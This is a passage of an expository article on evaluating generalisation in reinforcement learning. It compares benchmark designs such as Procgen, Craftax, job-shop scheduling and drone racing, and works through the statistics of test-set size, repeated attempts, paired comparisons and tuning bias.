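The extreme version also moves every property out of range at once, so a failure cannot be traced to one of them. Kirk and colleagues describe finer tests. In their example, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Setting both to 0.5 tests a new combination of familiar values, which they call combinatorial interpolation. Setting friction to 1.1 and gravity to 1.5 tests extrapolation, since neither value appeared in training. They expect standard methods to perform poorly at extrapolation, because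 nothing in training determines how the policy should respond to such values.

In their stress tests of language models, Chen and colleagues also measured performance at increasing distances from the training problems. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, shift a task in regular steps. In one example, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and its starting point and the goal both move one unit left from each task to the next. The agent trains on a few of these tasks and is tested on others.

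They object that counting successes takes many test runs and does not show where an agent went wrong. Their alternative is a certificate, a neural network that assigns a number to each state of each task. They train it on demonstrations so that the number falls at every step towards the goal and is negative in unsafe states but not in safe ones. They then run an agent on unseen tasks and count the states that violate these rules. In their experiments, agents with fewer violations also solved more of the unseen tasks.

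The violations identify particular moments in an episode, which a success rate cannot do. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the demonstrations, not the new agent or the unseen tasks. An agent that reaches the goal safely by an unusual route might also collect violations, so the count needs checking against successes.

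## Comparing benchmark designs by what they measure, their precision and their cost

Reinforcement-learning benchmarks differ in where their training and test instances come from. The table compares five common designs. In the last two examples, agents schedule jobs on factory machines and fly racing drones through gates.

| Training instances | Test instances | Example | What it measures | What it leaves open |
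|---|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | The same one | Atari | Performance in that environment | Whether the skill works anywhere else |
| A fixed set | New ones from the same generator | Procgen with 200 or 500 levels | How much a method learns from limited data | How it would do with more data |
| A new one every episode | None, the training curve is the score | Procgen's sample-efficiency protocol, Craftax | How fast a method learns the distribution | How it would do with limited data |
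| A new one every episode | A fixed set from the same generator | Job-shop scheduling | How good a particular checkpoint is | Performance outside the distribution |
| A changing set of generated ones | A different distribution | Drone racing | Whether the skill carries over | Why it fails, if it does |

### One environment or a fixed set

Atari researchers usually train and test an agent on the same game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), for example, reports the average score over 100 consecutive training episodes. It uses sticky actions, which Cobbe and colleagues consider a superficial remedy because the agent keeps encountering nearly identical situations. Machado and colleagues added alternative game modes to the Atari platform, giving experimenters some variants to test on.

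A fixed training set represents a shortage of data better than full resampling does. Suppose a company has the plans of 200 warehouses and wants a robot that can work in the next warehouse the company builds. It cannot generate real warehouses at will, so it needs a method that learns as much as possible from those 200, and a benchmark with 200 training levels and new test levels tests for this. If the company had a realistic warehouse generator, full resampling would be the closer match.

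### Resampling with and without a separate test

Matthews and colleagues compare agents by reward in Craftax, which generates a new world for every episode. They propose one benchmark with a budget of a billion steps, which takes about an hour on a single graphics card, and another with a million steps, which can take seconds. The design suits their purpose because the difficulty lies in exploring and planning within a world. Their agents had made no progress on the harder achievements after a billion steps, so they had little skill to test in other worlds.

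Two methods need a separate test when their training curves come from different instances, as in the job-shop study. A job shop is a workshop where each job must visit the machines in its own fixed order, and the agent decides which operation to schedule next. *Curriculum Learning with GNN-based Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling* (Vasudevan, Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) compared a curriculum that moves from small shops to large ones with training at the final size throughout. It used the training framework from *Scalable Production Scheduling* (Hoss, Link and Klarmann, 2026), which samples a new instance for every episode.

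The test set had 140 instances from the same generator with a different seed, 20 at each of seven sizes from 8 × 8 (eight jobs on eight machines) to 30 × 30. The score was the percentage by which the agent's schedule took longer than that of a standard dispatching rule, so lower is better. These are the changes due to the curriculum, in percentage points:

| Final training size | Average over all seven sizes | Final size only | Training time saved |
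|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | About the same | 1.2 worse | 20 hours |
| 25 × 25 | 1.6 better | 1.3 worse | 40 hours |
| 30 × 30 | 8.1 better | 8.6 better | 50 hours |

For 25 × 25 shops, the average over all seven sizes and the average at the final size lead to opposite conclusions. The agents trained at a single size had never seen the other six, so 120 of the 140 test instances were outside their training distribution. The average over all sizes therefore mixes in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, and Vasudevan and colleagues were right to report the final size separately.

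In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a drone on many generated race tracks in parallel and tested it on unseen generated tracks and four human-designed ones. They replaced a training track only when the agent's return on it seemed to have levelled off, which happened about 3,000 times during training, so the design lies between a fixed set of tracks and full resampling. The agent trained on many tracks had a success rate of 69.8% on unseen tracks, compared with 0% for agents trained on only one. But the single-track agents were faster on their own tracks. In simulation, the general agent took 9% to 37% longer per lap on the four human-designed tracks. If the race track is known in advance, training and testing on that track is still the sensible design.

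A test on a shifted distribution should come with a test on new instances from the training distribution. If a drone trained on generated tracks crashes on a human-designed one, only a test on new generated tracks can show whether its skill failed to carry over or it never learned to fly well. The same applies to Justesen and colleagues' tests on human-designed game levels.

### Procgen under both protocols

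Procgen's games work with either a fixed training set or full resampling, so researchers can compare the two designs directly. On the hard setting, an agent trains for 200 million steps per game, which takes about 24 GPU-hours and 60 CPU-hours. Three runs of each of the 16 games under both designs would take about 2,304 GPU-hours. The easy setting needs 25 million steps and about 3 GPU-hours per game, which reduces the total to about 288 GPU-hours.

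Cobbe and colleagues thought it impractical to repeat their experiments with many set sizes for every new method because of the computation required. They recommended 500 levels on the hard setting because generalisation begins to take effect near that size. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement of the suite, gives a range of 500 to 1,000 levels for this effect. Nearly every method would fail the test with far fewer levels, and the results would approach those of full resampling if there were far more.

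Cobbe and colleagues used both protocols to compare four networks. Three used the IMPALA design with one, two or four times the usual number of channels, and the widest had about 16 times as many parameters as the standard version. The fourth, a small network common in Atari research, learned almost nothing. Larger networks learned faster from unlimited levels and did better on new levels after training on 500, although the benefit varied between games.

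This comparison gave every network the same number of steps, although larger networks need more computation per step. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, fixed the total computation instead, so larger networks trained on fewer steps. The best network size generally grew with the computation budget, but in Craftax a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that agents at the middle budget were replacing skill at fighting enemies with skill at finding the way into the dungeon, which did not require a larger network.

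The limit on training steps also matters when comparing record scores. Zheng and colleagues raised the best published Craftax score from 20.6% to 54.0%, but their agent trained for 135 billion steps, compared with 4 billion for the previous record holder.

### The same teams with unlimited levels and with 200

A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 tested ten finalist teams under both protocols. As Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, describe, agents trained for 8 million steps per game, with unlimited levels in one track and 200 in the other. They then played 1,000 random levels of each of 20 games. The table shows four of the teams and the organisers' baseline, with normalised scores:

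| Team | Unlimited levels | 200 levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.768 (1st) | 0.608 (1st) | 0.160 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.734 (2nd) | 0.445 (8th) | 0.290 |
| three_thirds | 0.692 (6th) | 0.369 (10th) | 0.322 |
| MSRL | 0.670 (7th) | 0.529 (2nd) | 0.141 |
| PPO baseline | 0.370 | 0.200 | 0.169 |

The rank correlation between the two tracks is only 0.30 across the ten finalists. All ten beat the baseline in both tracks, so either protocol would have been enough to identify the large improvements, but the good methods rank differently in the two tracks.

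MSRL used ordinary PPO with careful tuning and a penalty on large network weights. It lost the least of the ten teams when the supply of levels shrank. The score with 200 levels can be written as

score with unlimited levels − loss from having only 200.

This penalty, like other remedies for overfitting, mainly reduces the loss. Full resampling therefore hides most of its benefit, as Cobbe and colleagues expected.

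The competition does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because MSRL tuned many other settings and teams could enter different programs in the two tracks. But the result is what one would expect if the penalty worked, and MSRL would have ranked seventh on a benchmark with only unlimited levels.

### Many instances or many attempts

Suppose an agent always solves 44% of mazes, never solves 24%, and solves each of the remaining 32% half the time. Its true success rate is 60%. The success rate measured on N mazes with m attempts at each can differ from 60% because the sampled mazes happen to be easier or harder than average, or because the agent is lucky or unlucky in its attempts.

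Let B be the variance of the success rate between mazes, and W the average variance of a single attempt within a maze. (W is not the window length here.) For this agent,

B = 0.44 × 0.4² + 0.24 × 0.6² + 0.32 × 0.1² = 0.16

W = 0.32 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.08.

Averaging m attempts at the same maze divides W by m but does not change B. Averaging over N independently drawn mazes divides both by N, so the variance of the test result is

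B/N + W/(Nm).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula for tests of language models, with questions in place of mazes. The standard error is its square root:

| Mazes | Attempts at each | Episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.3 |
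| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.49 |

Making 100 attempts at each of 100 mazes gives a barely more precise estimate than making one attempt at each. Using those 10,000 episodes on different mazes instead reduces the error by a factor of eight. For a fixed number of episodes, one attempt per instance is always the most precise design. But if building an instance takes the same resources as r attempts, the best number of attempts per instance is √(rW/B), where W is the variance between attempts at the same instance and B is the variance between instances. For this agent, that number is two when r = 8.

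Repeated attempts are also useful when nobody can make more instances. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A second attempt at each question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

Treating 10,000 results from 100 mazes as independent is an easy mistake, and it gives a standard error of 0.49 points when the real one is 4.0. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages.

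Making the agent always take its most probable action would reduce W to zero in Procgen, whose games are deterministic, but it changes the policy under test and can increase B. If a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, always giving the likelier answer turns every rate into 0 or 1 and raises B from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single attempt was already 1/4, so a test with one attempt per question is no more precise than before, and repeating questions no longer helps.

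B matters only if the test instances represent a larger population, so someone who wants a high score in one Atari game can ignore it. The drone's four human-designed tracks are interesting mainly as examples of what people design. The general agent completed all four, but even if the tracks had been chosen at random, four successes would only rule out failure rates above 53% at 95% confidence.

### A smooth curve can be wrong throughout

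The formula also shows a drawback of plotting test scores on a fixed set during training. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that such a curve shows the noise in a model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. If the 100 test mazes happen to be easy for the agent, every point on the curve is too high. With many attempts at each maze, the curve can be smooth and still be 4 points off throughout.

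With full resampling, every window of episodes contains new mazes, so the training curve does not have this constant error and its fluctuations reflect both kinds of noise.

### Testing two agents on the same instances

A fixed test set has an advantage when the aim is to compare agents. If two agents play the same N mazes, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(B₁ + B₂ − 2C)/N + (W₁ + W₂)/(Nm),

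where C is the covariance of their success rates across mazes. C is positive if mazes that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other. If the agents play separate random sets, the term with C disappears, because an easy set for one agent does not come with an easy set for the other.

Take two agents with the variances above and a correlation of 0.75 between their success rates, so that C = 0.12. The standard errors of the difference on 100 mazes, in percentage points, are:

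| | One attempt at each maze | 100 attempts at each maze |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mazes | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| The same mazes | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Comparing scores on the same mazes removes most of the variance between mazes. The remaining variance comes largely from luck in the attempts, so repeating attempts improves the precision of a comparison more than that of a single score.

Wang found the same pattern in language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant if their scores are analysed separately. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

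Wang also used a fixed set of 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The difference was 1.7 standard errors when the runs were compared task by task, and 3.5 when each task's results were also averaged over five successive checkpoints. However, like a running mean of training returns, this average describes a series of policies, not just the last one.

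Two agents could also train on the same list of seeds, but each would encounter a given instance only once, before it had finished learning. A fixed test set lets the experimenter compare any two checkpoints on the same instances, even if someone else trained one of them years earlier.

Zheng and colleagues reserved 1,024 shared instances each of StarPilot and Craftax and treated every instance as a match, won by the agent with the higher return. They used the win rates to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. These ratings rose more predictably with computation than mean returns did, so they gave better forecasts for larger training runs.

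However, the ratings don't measure the size of a win. An agent that scores 11 against its opponent's 10 on nine instances and 0 against 10 on the tenth wins 90% of its matches, but its mean return is 9.9, below the opponent's 10.

### How tuning wears out a test set

Testing repeatedly on the same instances can bias the final result only if the scores influence decisions, as when a researcher tries many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best test score. Vasudevan and colleagues scored their agents on the 140 instances throughout training, which does not bias the final result as long as no decision depended on those scores.

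Suppose there are 100 versions, all with a true success rate of 60%, the variances above and a correlation of 0.75 between any two. Each plays the same 100 mazes once. Some of the luck is common to all versions and does not affect which one wins. The luck specific to each version has a standard deviation of

√((0.25 × 0.16 + 0.08)/100) = 3.5 points.

The best of 100 equally good versions scores on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 69%. If the researcher retests it on the same mazes, its lucky attempts are unlikely to recur, but it still averages 63% because the selection favoured a version that suits those mazes. Its average falls back to 60% only on new mazes. With 10,000 test mazes, the best version's first score would be inflated by 0.9 points instead of 9.

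The learning algorithm makes a policy depend on the fixed set of instances it is trained on, and a researcher who tunes on a fixed test set makes the policy depend on those test instances too.

In the Procgen competition, the organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions, and almost all participants tuned their settings. They hid four of the 20 games in the final, so nobody could practise on them. Hiding games protects against tuning to particular games, which new levels of familiar games cannot do. The protection was incomplete because the hidden games had also counted towards the scores in earlier rounds.

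The final ranking also introduced selection, because each team's score was the best of three trials. If the trials have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of three is on average 0.017 above the mean, so this rule favors methods with erratic results.

A researcher with a generator can draw new instances for the final test after making all decisions. Zheng and colleagues report hyperparameter search results on their reserved instances, with up to 196 combinations of learning rate, batch size and network size per budget. This probably has little effect on their findings, because the set is large and they used the search to fit simple trends instead of just picking the best combination.

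### Variation between training runs

So far, the calculations have been about trained agents. A claim about a training method also has to allow for luck in training. Let T be the variance of the true success rate between runs. If R agents from separate runs play the same N mazes, and all find the same mazes hard, the variance of their average score is

T/R + B/N + W/(RNm).

More test mazes do not reduce the first term, and more training runs do not reduce the second. Suppose the true success rates of different runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. With one attempt per maze, the standard errors are:

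| Training runs | 100 test mazes | 10,000 test mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

Testing on an instance usually takes much less compute than a training run. In Procgen, 10,000 test episodes of 200 steps would total 2 million steps, or 1% of a training run on the hard setting. It therefore makes sense to test on enough instances to make their contribution to the sampling error negligible, and to use the rest of the compute for training runs.

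Published error bars often cover only one source of error. The bands in the job-shop study show the standard deviation between three training runs on the same 140 instances, so they don't include error from the choice of instances. In Hoss and colleagues' figures for 100 shops of size 20 × 20, the time to finish all jobs had a standard deviation of 5.6% of its mean. As a rough estimate, an average over 20 shops would then have a standard error of about 1.2%. Comparing the methods on the same shops removes part of this error, but the curriculum's losses of 1.2 and 1.3 points at the final size could still easily be due to chance. The gain of 8.6 points at 30 × 30 is too large for the choice of 20 shops to explain.

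Luck in training is harder to rule out with three runs, because three results give a poor estimate of the spread. A 95% confidence interval from three runs extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with about two with many runs. Hoss and colleagues' results suggest that luck can have a large effect. Their specialised agent for 20 × 20 shops finished 4.4% sooner than their general agent, although the general agent had also trained only on 20 × 20 shops. Different runs or settings could explain this.

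Matthews and colleagues trained each curriculum method ten times in Craftax but tested on only 20 fixed levels, and their error bands don't include the uncertainty from the choice of levels. They suggest another reason most methods differed little: the test levels came from the normal generator, while curricula tend to help more on levels of a different kind.

### What to report

Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly which protocol they used, because small differences between protocols can favour different methods. For training, a reader needs to know the number of instances or the generator's settings, any curriculum or cached resets, and how many steps and how much computation training took. For testing, a reader needs to know where the instances came from, how many there were, how many attempts the agent made at each, how the checkpoint and actions were chosen, what a random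 policy scores, and whether anyone tuned on the same instances.

Researchers should also report the number of training runs and whether the error bars reflect variation across runs, instances or both. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. For comparisons between two models, Miller also recommends reporting the average difference per question, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. If researchers also publish the test seeds and the return on every instance, others can compare new agents with old ones on the same instances without retraining the old ones.

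A simple experiment can be reported with all these details in a few lines, as in this invented example: "We trained ten PPO agents for 200 million steps each, with a new level in every episode, full resets and no curriculum. Each run took 24 GPU-hours. We tested the final checkpoints on 10,000 levels from the same generator, none of which we had used for tuning. With sampled actions and one attempt per level, the checkpoints solved 72.4% of the levels, while random play solved 31.0%. The standard error is 1.6 points and accounts for variation across both training runs and levels."
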